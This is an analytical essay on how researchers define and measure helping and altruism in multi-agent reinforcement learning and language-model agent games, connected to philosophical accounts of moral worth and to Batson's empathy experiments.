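In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) used the linear model to define helping. A helper's reward is a positive multiple of another agent's expected reward, minus a penalty for the helper's own actions. For a hinderer, the multiple is negative. The observer infers which goal best explains each agent's actions.

*Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs* (Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) extended this to agents that also have their own goals and don't know what others want. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the single-agent version of a Markov game.) In a Social MDP, an agent's reward is its reward for its own goal, plus a weight times its estimate of the other agent's reward, minus a penalty for its action. An agent is helping when that weight is positive.

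An agent's estimate of another agent's goals can include social goals, such as helping. In one example, a yellow robot wants to water a tree and a red robot brings it a watering can. If the yellow robot considers only what the red robot might want for itself, it follows the red robot around. If it considers that the red robot might want to help, it goes straight to the place where it can take the can.

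In a follow-up, *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (2021), Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues added competition, coercion and exchange to cooperation and conflict. A cooperating agent adds the other's estimated reward to its own, whatever the other intends towards it. An exchanging agent includes the other's goal in its reward only if it thinks the other is willing to exchange. If the other turns out to be unwilling, both agents go back to their own goals. One way to tell cooperation from exchange is therefore to make the partner stop returning favours and see whether the agent keeps helping.

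A coercing agent counts its own goal a second time, and adds or subtracts the other's estimated reward depending on what it thinks the other intends. Towards a cooperative partner, its reward before action costs is

2 × own goal + other's estimated reward

Apart from those costs, this is the same as cooperating with a weight of 0.5. "Coercion" suggests forcing someone to act against their will, but the formula has no term for force or for the other agent's consent. It would class many mildly helpful agents as coercive.

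### How well the definitions match human judgement

To test the five definitions, Tejwani and colleagues made 72 short videos of two robots moving objects around a grid and asked 12 people what kind of interaction each one showed. People's confidence in each answer correlated with the model's at 0.784. The correlation was highest for cooperation (0.86) and conflict (0.84), followed by exchange (0.76), then competition and coercion (0.64 each). People identified the intended interaction 82% of the time, the model 73%, and a version of Ullman's method 46%.

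Much of that last gap comes from interactions that Ullman's method was not designed to represent. For cooperation alone, Ullman's method was right 76% of the time and the newer model 85%. The newer model also had an advantage because it used the same formulas, Social MDPs, that had controlled the robots in the videos. The human answers are better evidence, since people did not have the formulas and still usually recognised cooperation and exchange.

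### Inner objectives and visible behaviour

Ullman and colleagues compared their goal-based model with a purely behavioural rule that used ten visual cues, such as how far the agents were from each other and from their goals. Twenty people watched a large agent and a small one in a maze and judged what each was trying to do. Their judgements of helping correlated at 0.86 with the goal-based model and 0.67 with the rule. When the researchers fitted the rule to scenes without a movable boulder and tested it on scenes with one, its correlation with people's judgements across all goals was only 0.42. The large agent could help by pushing the small one, moving a boulder or getting out of the way, actions that have little in common visually.

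A definition by inner objective covers all of these and can also count a failed attempt as helping. But it doesn't always match what people mean by help. In one video, the large agent pushed the small one a step towards a flower it had almost reached, then left for a tree. People saw this as helping, but the model didn't classify it that way because an agent that wanted to help could have saved the effort of pushing. Ullman and colleagues add that people often help with goals they think are very unlikely to succeed, which their model also doesn't capture.

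Behavioural rules need fewer assumptions about the helper, as the table shows.

| Method | Assumption about rationality | Who knows the other's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a fixed sequence of acts | None | Nobody has to, though the researcher must choose acts that usually help |
| C/B bound | The helper always takes the better option | Helper and observer both know C and B |
| Ullman and colleagues | Agents usually take the better action | The helper knows the other's goal, and the observer infers it |
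| Social MDPs | Agents plan optimally in the experiments | Agents and observer infer it from behaviour |
| Villin and Dimitrakakis | Agents play at or near equilibrium | The agents know it, and the observer infers it |

If these assumptions are wrong, the observer can mistake ignorance or incompetence for indifference. Suppose a helper that places a high weight on its partner keeps bringing it red fruit, not knowing that the partner can digest only yellow. An observer who assumes that the helper knows this will conclude that it doesn't care whether its partner eats. An observer who allows for false beliefs can avoid this mistake, but must estimate both what the helper believes and what it wants from the same behaviour. Showing the helper what its partner can digest would separate the two explanations, since a switch to yellow fruit would mean that it hadn't known.

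## Sharing, contributing and punishing as measured acts

The methods for inferring how much weight an agent gives to others mostly start from an act with a clear helper and recipient. But researchers also call agents prosocial for joining a hunt, handing over points, contributing to a common pool or fining a cheat. In these acts, it is harder to tell who gained and who gave something up.

### When the group's total is the measure

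In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) define prosocial behaviours as those that increase the sum of all agents' rewards. They study Stag Hunt, where two players each choose between hunting a stag and foraging for mushrooms. Both get a high reward if they both hunt, but a player who hunts alone gets hurt. The table shows their medium-risk version, with the agent's payoff first.

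| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts | 2, 2 (total 4) | −6, 1 (total −5) |
| Agent forages | 1, −6 (total −5) | 1, 1 (total 2) |

If the partner hunts, the agent raises the total payoff from −5 to 4 by hunting too, which makes its choice very prosocial by this definition. But hunting also raises the agent's own payoff from 1 to 2, so an agent with no interest in its partner's payoff would do the same.

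Hunting can be a sacrifice if the agent is unsure what its partner will do. If the partner hunts with probability 0.8, hunting is worth 0.4 to the agent on average and foraging is worth 1. The agent gives up 0.6 by hunting, and its partner gains 6.4 on average. A selfish agent would hunt only if it put the probability above 7/8, while one that valued both payoffs equally would hunt if it put the probability above 7/16. The experimenter therefore has to know what the agent expected before interpreting its choice.

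Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, define a prosocial agent as one that maximises (1 − α) times its own reward plus α times its partner's. They proved that a higher α in either player enlarges the set of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting the stag. In their two-player experiments, making one agent prosocial improved outcomes almost as much as making both prosocial.

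Because pairs settle on either always hunting or always foraging, an agent that gives more weight to its partner's reward (a higher α) can also earn more reward itself. Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend making an agent prosocial in such games even if its designer cares only about that agent's payoff.

The group total also doesn't measure pure transfers, because it stays the same when an agent gives 5 of its points to a partner with none.

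### Gifts that cost the giver and gifts that do not

In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) gave agents an action that hands reward to others. They used Harvest, a game by Perolat and colleagues in which agents can pick too many apples and knock one another out. Each gift was worth 1 point, split among the agents in range.

| Version | Limit on gifts | What the giver loses | Collapse in apple harvests during training |
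|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | None | 1 point per gift | No, only a brief dip |
| Fixed budget | 40 points per episode | Nothing | Yes |
| Replenishable budget | 1 point for every 2 apples collected | Nothing | Yes |
| No gifts | – | – | Yes |

The collapses lasted from roughly episode 1,500 to episode 3,500. Agents with zero-sum gifts did not collapse and reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

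Lupu and Precup attribute the survival of the apples mainly to agents knocking each other out, rather than to generosity. Agents act mostly at random early in training, so in the zero-sum version an agent near others kept giving gifts by chance and losing points. It could avoid this by knocking the others out first. Agents in this version therefore learned to aim earlier, and could already do so when apples ran short and having fewer pickers let more regrow. When giving and knocking out were both switched off, these agents also picked apples more sparingly than the others for part of training. In every version, agents eventually almost stopped giving.

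Judging these gifts by the group total ranks them in the wrong order. The total rises by a point when an agent gives from a budget and loses nothing, but stays the same when an agent makes a zero-sum gift and loses a point.

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues added zero-sum gifts of 10 points to Stag Hunt. A player's payoff changes by

−(own gift) + (sum of the others' gifts) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of players. Whatever the others do, a player earns more by giving nothing, so nobody gives at equilibrium. The gifts still affected where training ended up. The table shows how many of 1,024 runs ended with both players hunting.

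| Payoff for hunting alone | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues say that gifts make hunting less risky. But by their formula, a player receives the same gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift can't make hunting more attractive than foraging.

The learning rule in their mathematical analysis suggests another explanation. It strengthens each action that does better than the agent's current average, in proportion to how often the agent already takes it. For example, two agents might hunt 80% of the time and, independently of that, give 10 points half the time. Foraging without giving earns 0.6 more than hunting without giving, but both earn far more than the average, which giving pulls down. The rule at first strengthens hunting more, because the agents hunt four times as often. Giving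 may therefore act as a mistake that loses many points, and agents may shift towards whatever they already tended to do as they learn to avoid it.

### Paying into a common pool

In a public goods game, each of n players receives an endowment e and puts some part of it, c, into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by r and divides it equally. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) writes each player's payoff as

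e − c + (r/n) × (sum of all contributions)

where r is between 1 and n. Under that condition, every unit contributed raises the group's total but lowers the contributor's own payoff.

The public goods game in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) has four players with 20 credits each, and every credit contributed returns 0.4 credits to each player. A contributor therefore loses 0.6 credits for each credit contributed, while the other three players gain 1.2 in total.

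| Contributions | Final credits | Group total | Given up by each contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 26, 26, 26, 26 | 104 | 6 |
| 20, 20, 0, 0 | 16, 16, 36, 36 | 104 | 12 |

Both groups reach 104, but in one of them two players made the whole sacrifice and the other two profited from it.

The final credits show who contributed, but only because everyone started with the same amount and contributing takes no skill. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) used a similar measure in Harvest, where skill matters. They ranked an agent as more cooperative the further its reward fell below the group's average, so an agent that was bad at finding apples would have ranked as highly cooperative. For Clean Up, they counted the steps each agent spent cleaning the river. This count better records who did the work, but it doesn't measure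 how many apples the cleaner missed.

### Behind the scores in a cooperation contest

The Melting Pot contest also used a group average as the score. Its organisers tested agents from 23 teams with unfamiliar partners in 51 scenarios. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which abilities had produced the scores. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the kinds of cooperation it demanded. Tešić and colleagues kept seven labels that were associated with lower scores, including reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching and following conventions.

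Each entry has seven estimated abilities, one for each demand a scenario can make, and a base chance, ρ, of success where a demand is absent. Its expected score is the product of seven factors, one per demand. Each factor is the matching ability, θ, if the scenario has that demand, and ρ if it doesn't. An entry should therefore score ρ⁷ in a scenario with none of the seven demands and θρ⁶ in one that demands only reciprocity.

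Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, so they did especially well in scenarios that demanded none of this cooperation. Some lower-scoring entries were estimated to be better at reciprocating, following conventions and dealing with newcomers. The organisers had reported that the winning team hand-coded its policy for particular worlds. Tešić and colleagues suggest that several leading teams, including some that used learning, may have specialised in situations where cooperating brought no advantage.

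Under the formula, an ability estimate measures how well an entry maintains its score when a scenario adds a demand. Suppose entry A scores 0.7 with no demands and 0.5 when a scenario demands reciprocity, while entry B scores 0.5 in both. Their estimated abilities for reciprocity are about 0.68 and 0.91, although they do equally well where reciprocity matters. A weak entry can therefore look like a strong cooperator because its score was already low without the demand. The estimates also use only the agents' own rewards, so an entry that exploited its partners in a scenario labelled "reciprocity" would get credit for reciprocity.

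### Language-model agents in a crowded city

A language-model agent reads a description of its situation and writes what it will do. Any points in that description are an environment reward only within the story. They usually don't train the model, which learned earlier from rewards that may have been unrelated to them.

In a money-sharing game, a language model that gives away 50 imaginary dollars is no worse off, and it may be imitating generous people in its training text. Its gift is therefore weaker evidence of altruism than a gift from a person who could have spent the money. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers commonly interpret the amount given as the degree of altruism because pure self-interest predicts giving nothing.

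In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025), 225 agents chose where to live among nine neighbourhoods with room for 50 each. If d is the fraction of a neighbourhood that is full, each resident earns 2d points up to half full and 1.5 − d beyond that. Everyone does best with 25 residents in each neighbourhood, which gives every agent 1 point. An agent in a neighbourhood that is less than half full can often earn more by moving to a popular one, but this lowers its neighbours' scores.

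Li and colleagues sorted the models into "Altruistic Optimizers", such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "Adaptive Egoists", such as o1-mini and o3-mini. Without a public message board, 53.8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's actions counted as altruistic and none of o3-mini's did. With a board, the altruistic share rose from 0% to 22.7% for Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 31.2% to 6.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

The "altruistic" actions in these percentages include those that helped the group at no loss to the agent, so the percentages don't measure sacrifice. The published reasoning logs are more useful because they contain the amounts. The implied weights below come from the same linear model as before.

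| Model and choice | Own gain from moving | Others' gain from the move | Implied weight on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, moves | −0.02 | +1.42 | Above 0.014 |
| o1-mini, stays | −0.52 | +0.92 | Below 0.57 |
| o1-mini, moves | +0.02 | −1.46 | Below 0.014 |

In its "altruistic sacrifice", DeepSeek-R1 gave up 0.02 points so that others could gain 71 times as much. That choice is compatible with weighting others' points at 0.02 times its own or at 2 times. At the next step DeepSeek-R1 earned 1.00, more than before it moved. o1-mini, whose refusal to move sounds selfish in the log, would have lost 0.52 points by moving, 26 times as much as DeepSeek-R1 gave up.

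The clearest evidence of selfishness is o1-mini's other choice, though it was partly a mistake. By the published formula, the group's loss of 1.44 points fits only a move from a neighbourhood of 24 residents to one of 26. The move appeared to gain the agent 0.02, but its own arrival raised the second neighbourhood to 27 residents, who earn 0.96 each, the same as the agent earned before.

The instructions may also have encouraged altruism. In the main experiment, they asked each agent to explain its choice by considering both its own reward and the collective reward.

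### Moral types competing for survival

*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a hunter-gatherer world in which agents can gather, hunt, rob, fight, reproduce and give health points away. An agent dies when its health points run out, so giving them away can threaten its survival. One agent repeatedly gave up health for its offspring until it could no longer recover.

The prompt assigns each agent a moral type. Universal agents care about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who care in return, kin-focused agents about relatives, and selfish agents about themselves. Children inherit their parents' type. Each run began with two agents of each type, and a type counted as surviving if any of its members were alive at step 80.

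| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce resources | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Universal agents survived in 12 of the 20 runs and selfish agents in 4. Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival, and that universal agents do best when it is hard to judge whom to trust. The runs with hidden types fit the second claim, but with less time to communicate, reciprocal agents survived more often. With four runs per setting, a difference of one run means little.

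An agent that gives away health loses something that matters in its world, but the gift isn't evidence of the model's own inclinations because, as Zhou and colleagues say, individual agents are following instructions. They describe their finding as which type of agent survives, which is close to the question biologists ask about altruism. If generous agents outlive selfish ones because others help them back, their generosity may not lower their lifetime fitness.

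### Paying to punish

*Internal vs. External* (2026) defines costly peer punishment as voluntarily incurring a personal cost to reduce another agent's payoff. In its public goods game, an agent can pay 1 token to remove 3 from another. When groups of language-model agents discussed which rules to adopt, none proposed such punishment in 30 runs. They did propose penalties, but the simulation would have enforced them, at no cost to any punisher.

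Punishing can leave the punisher better off if the game continues. In the four-player game above, a player who keeps all 20 credits saves 12 by not contributing. If each credit spent on punishment removes 3 from its target, another player can take those 12 away by spending 4. If the free-rider then contributes everything in the next round, the punisher receives 8 from that contribution and ends up 4 ahead. In the last round, the punisher would simply lose the 4 credits, because there are no later contributions to make up for them.

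*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) removed this incentive by using new players in every round. One player divides 30 points with another, keeping between 15 and 20. An observer with 10 points can then reduce the divider's points to zero by giving up a set number of their own, which varies from 0 to 9. The experiment compared 1,017 people with 4,068 agents based on four language models. Each agent had the profile of one of the participants.

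People punished less as the price rose. The models punished more often than people did and were less sensitive to price, and GPT-3.5 punished more as the price rose. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded to price more than GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 did. The models punished much more often once the split was even slightly unequal, and their punishment rate stayed high as the inequality grew. An agent that punishes nearly every unfair split does so at almost the same rate whatever the price, but a maximum price of 9 may be too low to find the point where it would stop.

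The models had no real stakes. For people, each point was worth 0.01 yuan, so the most expensive punishment cost only 0.09 yuan, about one US cent. Asking people and models to report emotions also made both punish more, so a cost curve measured with such questions may not apply when they aren't asked.

It is also unclear whom the punishment helps. Suppose the divider keeps 20 points, the other player gets 10, and the observer gives up 5 to punish. The three players' total falls from 40 to 15, and the player who got the smaller share gains nothing. By the group-total definition, this is one of the least prosocial acts available. It can be called altruistic only if it brings a benefit outside the round, such as deterring future unfairness.

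### Whether a stated loss works as a loss

Later studies provide ways to check whether the points in a prompt affect a model's choices as a real loss would. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 open-weight models in several games. In one, an agent could accept an offered share of 100 points or reject it and receive 40. An agent maximises its points by rejecting offers below 40 and accepting those above. Only the one model trained for reasoning switched at the right place, and two models moved their threshold in the wrong direction.

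In another game, swapping the order of two options reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. If a model doesn't respond sensibly to points when only its own are at stake, its willingness to give them up is weak evidence that it cares about anyone else. But these models ran on a single consumer graphics card, so the leading models of 2026 may do better.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, studied a higher stake, permanent removal from the group. Five agents need seven fish each per round, but in the harshest version the lake can sustain a catch of only 28, enough for four. The agents write rules as short programs and vote on them. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85% of the time when they would remove another agent, and 3% of the time when they would remove itself. In a separate test with a fixed rule, one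 sentence of framing could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%, so a single figure for willingness to sacrifice would reflect the prompt as much as the model.

Experimenters can also design tasks in which helping uses up something the agent needs. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents had a limited number of turns for their own work and could use some of them to do favours for another agent. Unprompted, they did favours in 86% of tasks with 15 turns, 43% with eight and none with four. When agents with four turns were told to help where possible, the rate rose to 87%, so four turns had been enough for them to help.

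*The Energy Society* (2026) gives each agent a budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Generating text uses up the budget, and an agent that exhausts it stops operating. Agents can recommend actions to one another, but writing advice uses the adviser's tokens and so shortens its own run. When the agents competed, some of the advice was self-serving.

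## What measured helping says about moral motives

An agent that shortens its own run by writing advice gives something up, and an experimenter can count the tokens. The count doesn't show why the agent gave them up. The argument behind the desert experiment of Mao and colleagues tries to get from the sacrifice to the reason for it. It goes roughly like this:

- Rising cost deters people less when they act for a moral reason than when they do the same thing for some other reason.
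- An experimenter can measure how much rising cost deters an agent.
- An agent that drops morally neutral tasks as they become costly isn't simply rigid.
- So if this agent keeps helping at costs that would make it drop a neutral task, it probably helps for a moral reason.

Mao and colleagues left out the neutral task and drew no conclusion about their own agents. If someone ran the whole comparison and an agent passed, how much we could conclude would depend mostly on the philosophical claim about moral reasons.

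### Kant's shopkeeper and three philanthropists

Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He does the right thing but doesn't seem to deserve moral credit for it. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) uses the title phrase to mean how much praise or blame a person deserves for an action, as distinct from how good the action is.

Philosophers disagree about what the shopkeeper lacks. Kant says the shopkeeper doesn't act for the sake of the moral law, and that any other motive will sometimes lead to wrong actions. Markovits (2010), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, argues instead that a person must act for the reasons that make the action right, and Arpaly agrees. On their view, someone who pulls a child out of a burning house because the child is in danger deserves credit, whether or not they think about duty.

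Their best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that it is wrong to help him. On Arpaly's reading, Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself. That is a moral reason for helping him, although Huck doesn't recognise it as one. Arpaly also imagines an extremist who thinks killing is wrong only when the victim belongs to his own group, and who spares a woman because she belongs to it. He wants to do the right thing and does it, but for a reason that has nothing to do with why killing is wrong.

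Reliability alone doesn't give an action moral worth. Arpaly imagines a world in which an invisible hand always makes honest dealing profitable. A shopkeeper who cares only about profit would never cheat anyone there, but he would still act well only by accident, much as someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal reads a good book by accident. The same is true of a simulated helper that feeds its partner in every test, but only to protect its own later meals.

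The link with sacrifice comes from Arpaly's account of how much praise people deserve when they act for moral reasons. One philanthropist keeps helping others through a severe depression. Another helps as long as nothing serious is on her mind. A third gives to charity on a whim because the phone rang and her credit card was near the bed. Arpaly thinks all three act for moral reasons, but the first deserves the most praise because her concern is deepest. Other things being equal, the more someone cares about something, the more it takes to stop them acting for its sake.

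### What a rising cost measures

Arpaly's account supports using how much someone will sacrifice to help as a measure of how much they care, once it is clear what they care about, but gives much less support to using it to find out what that is. The fair-weather philanthropist stops helping early although her reason is moral, and a person with a strong selfish reason may keep helping for a long time.

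Mao and colleagues' volunteer who wants to impress a date shows the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a volunteer loses 1 point for each hour of a shift. A public-spirited volunteer values the help given in a shift at 4 points. The suitor doesn't value the help, but values the date's company at 10. If the organisers lengthen the shifts, the public-spirited volunteer quits when they pass 4 hours and the suitor stays until they pass 10, so the suitor looks more moral. If the organisers send the date elsewhere instead, the suitor quits and the public-spirited volunteer carries on.

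Widening the desert is like lengthening the shifts. The experiment has no equivalent of sending the date away, which would mean removing whatever the tall agent gains when the short agent eats. Animal researchers call this devaluation and use it to distinguish purposive actions, which stop when their reward loses its value, from habits, which don't. With a trained agent whose learning is switched off, the experimenter would also have to make the change visible, because the agent can't respond to a lost reward unless something it observes changes.

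A cost curve alone also doesn't show how strong the concern is, even when it is genuine. In *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, Fearnley (2022) describes two employees who each give a £500 bonus to UNICEF for good reasons. Kirke paces for hours first, because his concern for the children, with a strength of 50, only just outweighs his wish to keep the bonus, at 49. Lola's concern has a strength of only 40, but she feels no temptation and gives at once.

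If an experimenter made giving 2 units harder on the same scale, Kirke would stop, while Lola would continue until it was 40 units harder. The curve measures how far concern outweighs opposing motives, and Kirke has the stronger concern but the smaller margin. Philosophers disagree about which of them deserves more praise. On Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's theory, Kirke does, because his act shows the stronger desire for the good. Fearnley replies that this penalises Lola for not being tempted.

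The same problem affects simulated helpers. Two agents may give their partner's reward the same weight, but if one earns twice as much reward from each fruit it eats, it will give up only half as many fruits for the same benefit to its partner. An experimenter has to measure how much reward an agent gets from eating the fruit itself before interpreting how much it gives up for others.

### What a neutral task rules out

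Comparing helping with a neutral task is supposed to identify agents that ignore cost in general. Suppose an agent carries fruit to its partner and stones to a pile, and the log of its odds of making a trip equals the trip's value minus its cost. The values below are invented.

| Task | Value to the agent | Trips made at cost 0 | Trips made at cost 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying fruit to the partner | 10 | over 99.9% | 98% |
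| Carrying stones | 5 | 99% | 27% |

When neither task carries a penalty, the two look equally attractive. As the penalty rises, the agent stops delivering the stones but keeps delivering the fruit, so it meets both of Mao and colleagues' criteria. But the tasks differ only in that fruit deliveries are worth more to the agent, and the calculation doesn't depend on why. A simulated parent that earns points only when its child eats would meet the criteria just as well as one that cared about the child.

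Comparing helping with a neutral task that the agent values equally doesn't solve the problem, because the two curves would be identical unless the agent weighed sacrifices differently when someone needed help, for instance by ignoring small ones altogether. Such a difference would be more interesting than mere persistence, since it would mean that the agent treats need as a special kind of reason. To look for it, the experimenter would have to match the tasks at a level of sacrifice where the agent performs each perhaps 70% of the time. If the agent performs both nearly always, the experimenter can't tell whether it values them equally.

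So the neutral task can rule out general rigidity, but a narrower kind can remain. There are at least three common sources of it:

- **Habit:** An agent may have practised feeding its partner so often that it no longer responds to the results, while it is still flexible about stones. Arpaly describes a teacher, Steve, who hasn't missed a class in 26 years. This is evidence of devotion to his students, but the evidence would lose its force if the same blind work ethic would have made him a punctual manager of children in an unsafe fireworks factory.
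- **Obsession:** A collector may cross a desert for a rare stamp but not for bread. An agent could be obsessed in the same way with moving yellow fruit.
- **Partiality:** Fearnley discusses parents who make great sacrifices for their own children but would refuse to let them bear a very small cost for the sake of many less fortunate children.

The experimenter can test for each of these separately. An agent that feeds its partner out of habit should keep doing so when feeding no longer helps the partner, and an agent obsessed with yellow fruit should stay fixed on it when the partner needs something else. To test for partiality, the experimenter can replace the partner with a stranger, or offer a choice between a small gain for the partner and a large one for several strangers.

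Partiality is the hardest of the three to classify. Isserow (2018), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, doubts that actions need to be robust in every respect to deserve praise, and by Fearnley's account thinks the devoted parents deserve praise for their actual sacrifices. An agent that helps only its partner may still do so for the partner's sake, but its cost curve then gives little evidence of how it would treat anyone else.

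### Evidence of moral worth or part of it

Suppose two agents both help across a desert of size 4, but one would also have helped at size 12 and the other would have stopped helping at size 6. Whether their acts have the same moral worth depends on whether it matters what an agent would have done in other circumstances.

Sorensen (2014), in *Counterfactual Situations and Moral Worth*, raises this question about Oskar Schindler, who saved hundreds of Jewish workers from the Nazis. Depending on his motives, he would have saved them in most situations similar to the real one, or in hardly any. Sorensen distinguishes five views, from counting only what Schindler actually did to counting only what he would have done in other situations. Sorensen defends a position between these extremes, on which both count but the actual situation counts most. If that is right, an agent's behaviour at size 12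 is part of what makes its help at size 4 praiseworthy. If only the actual situation counts, the behaviour at size 12 can at most be evidence of the agent's motive at size 4.

Markovits takes the second view. Her example is a fanatical dog-lover who risks his life to save a group of strangers, but would have abandoned them if his dog had been in danger at the same time. She thinks this doesn't make the rescue less worthy, and neither would his staying away if the risk had been greater.

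Fearnley disagrees about the general principle. On Fearnley's view, if Kirke would have kept his bonus had he been hungry, irritable or unable to remember his bank login, his donation was close to an accident and he deserves little credit. Fearnley therefore treats the robustness of a motive as part of moral worth, and measures it by what the person would have done in other circumstances.

Even so, Fearnley counts only fairly normal circumstances. Aisha runs a marathon for charity, but she wouldn't have run it if she had broken her ankle at the start. She deserves no less credit for that, because a broken ankle is abnormal and would have made the race far more demanding. Of the philosophers discussed here, Fearnley gives the most direct support to testing agents in other circumstances, but would exclude many of the most demanding ones. An experiment based on this account would use many ordinary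 variations, such as a slightly hungry helper or a partner in another corner, instead of increasing a single burden to an extreme.

Isserow explains why the dispute is hard to settle. An action deserves no credit if it was right only by accident, and ruling out accidents seems to require asking how the person would have acted in other circumstances. But that risks judging the person's character instead of the action. To avoid this, Isserow requires only that the person act competently from morally relevant concerns.

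These critics' worry applies to a cost curve because it averages many episodes at many costs, and so describes a standing policy, which is closer to a character trait than to a single act. It is safer to treat the curve as evidence about the motive behind any one act of help. Further facts can overturn such evidence, as Arpaly's example of the teacher shows.

### When a good agent should stop

A person who gave up a year's food to save someone else from missing lunch would be more foolish than admirable. Mao and colleagues accept that even a sincere volunteer eventually stops helping, but their criterion for helping sets no upper limit on sacrifice. Of two agents that pass the neutral test, the one willing to give up more counts as more moral, however little its partner gains.

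Varying both the benefit to the partner and the amount the helper must give up solves this problem. In the earlier model of an agent that may also like passing food, the most a helper will give up is p + λB, where p is how much it likes the act and λB is the weighted benefit to its partner. The table shows this limit, in fruit, for five invented helpers.

| Helper | Partner gains 0 | Partner gains 4 | Partner gains 8 |
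|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the partner's fruit half the weight of its own | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Gives it equal weight | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Gives it three times the weight | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| Only likes handing fruit over | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Acts from habit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

If an experimenter fixed the benefit at 4 and varied only the cost, four helpers would have cost limits of 2, 4, 12 and 3, and one would never stop helping. Ranking the helpers by persistence would put the one that acts from habit first, and would put the one that merely likes handing fruit over above one that gives real weight to its partner.

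With three levels of benefit, the experimenter can plot the limit against the benefit and fit a line. The slope is the weight on the partner, and the line's height at zero benefit is the satisfaction from the act itself. A slope above 1 means the helper gives up more than its partner gains. This is wasteful by the standards of impartial morality but admirable in some traditions, and the experiment can't show which view is right.

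The experimenter should also vary details that don't matter morally, such as the partner's colour or the side of the field it stands on. An agent that acts for the right reasons should respond to the size of the benefit and ignore these details. A helper that gives up a reward of 8 to feed blue partners but only 2 to feed green ones resembles Arpaly's extremist, whose decision to spare someone depended on that person's group.

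### Whether the agent has a concept of another's good

An agent could still get a slope of 1 by tracking a number. If a bar on the screen shows the partner's energy, and training rewarded the agent for keeping the bar high, its help will depend on the benefit exactly as the table requires. One can object that the agent doesn't help for the partner's sake, because it has no idea that anything is good or bad for the partner.

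In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) similarly requires moral agents to have moral concepts. Semler defines moral agents roughly as beings that can act from moral reasons and be responsible for what they do. In Semler's view, toddlers can act but aren't moral agents because they lack these concepts. The 18-month-olds who handed back dropped pens would therefore pass a helping test without being moral agents.

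The case of Huckleberry Finn suggests that the requirement for a single act is weaker. Huck doesn't believe that helping Jim is right, so he doesn't apply the concept of rightness to what he does, but he is aware of Jim as a person whose freedom matters. If Arpaly is right about him, a helper needs some grasp of what is good for its partner, but it doesn't need to classify its help as moral.

Semler argues that an agent can have a concept without conscious experience, but must be able to do more than use a word correctly in a few cases. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and that cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. A simulation could include a similar test. Suppose a helper learns to treat both hunger and cold in itself, but meets only hungry partners. If it has a general idea of what is good for an agent, it should bring a blanket to the first cold partner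 it sees, whereas if it has only learned to keep a partner's energy level high, it will bring food or do nothing. Success in one new case would be modest evidence of a general idea, since the helper might treat its partner's body as an extension of its own, but a designer can add more needs to test.

### Batson's easy way out

To see whether people helped only to end their own discomfort, Batson's tests gave them an easy way to leave. In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), Batson and colleagues had students watch a young woman called Elaine, who appeared to receive electric shocks and find them very hard to bear. The students could then offer to take her place.

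Some students knew that if they refused, they would have to keep watching, while others knew they had seen all they had to and could leave. The researchers also varied empathy by telling each student that Elaine's values and interests were either like or unlike the student's own. Each of the four groups had 11 students, and the table shows how many offered to take the shocks.

| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
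|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the student (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like the student (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Students with little empathy mostly left when they could, as expected if they wanted to stop feeling uncomfortable. Students with more empathy helped whether or not they could leave. The pattern across all four groups is important because a high rate of helping when leaving is hard could come from either motive.

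The design rules out only the selfish aims that leaving would satisfy. A student who expected to feel guilty afterwards couldn't escape the guilt by walking out. Robert Cialdini and colleagues later proposed that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up, an aim that leaving wouldn't satisfy either. Batson and others answered such proposals with further experiments, each offering a different way to get the selfish reward without helping.

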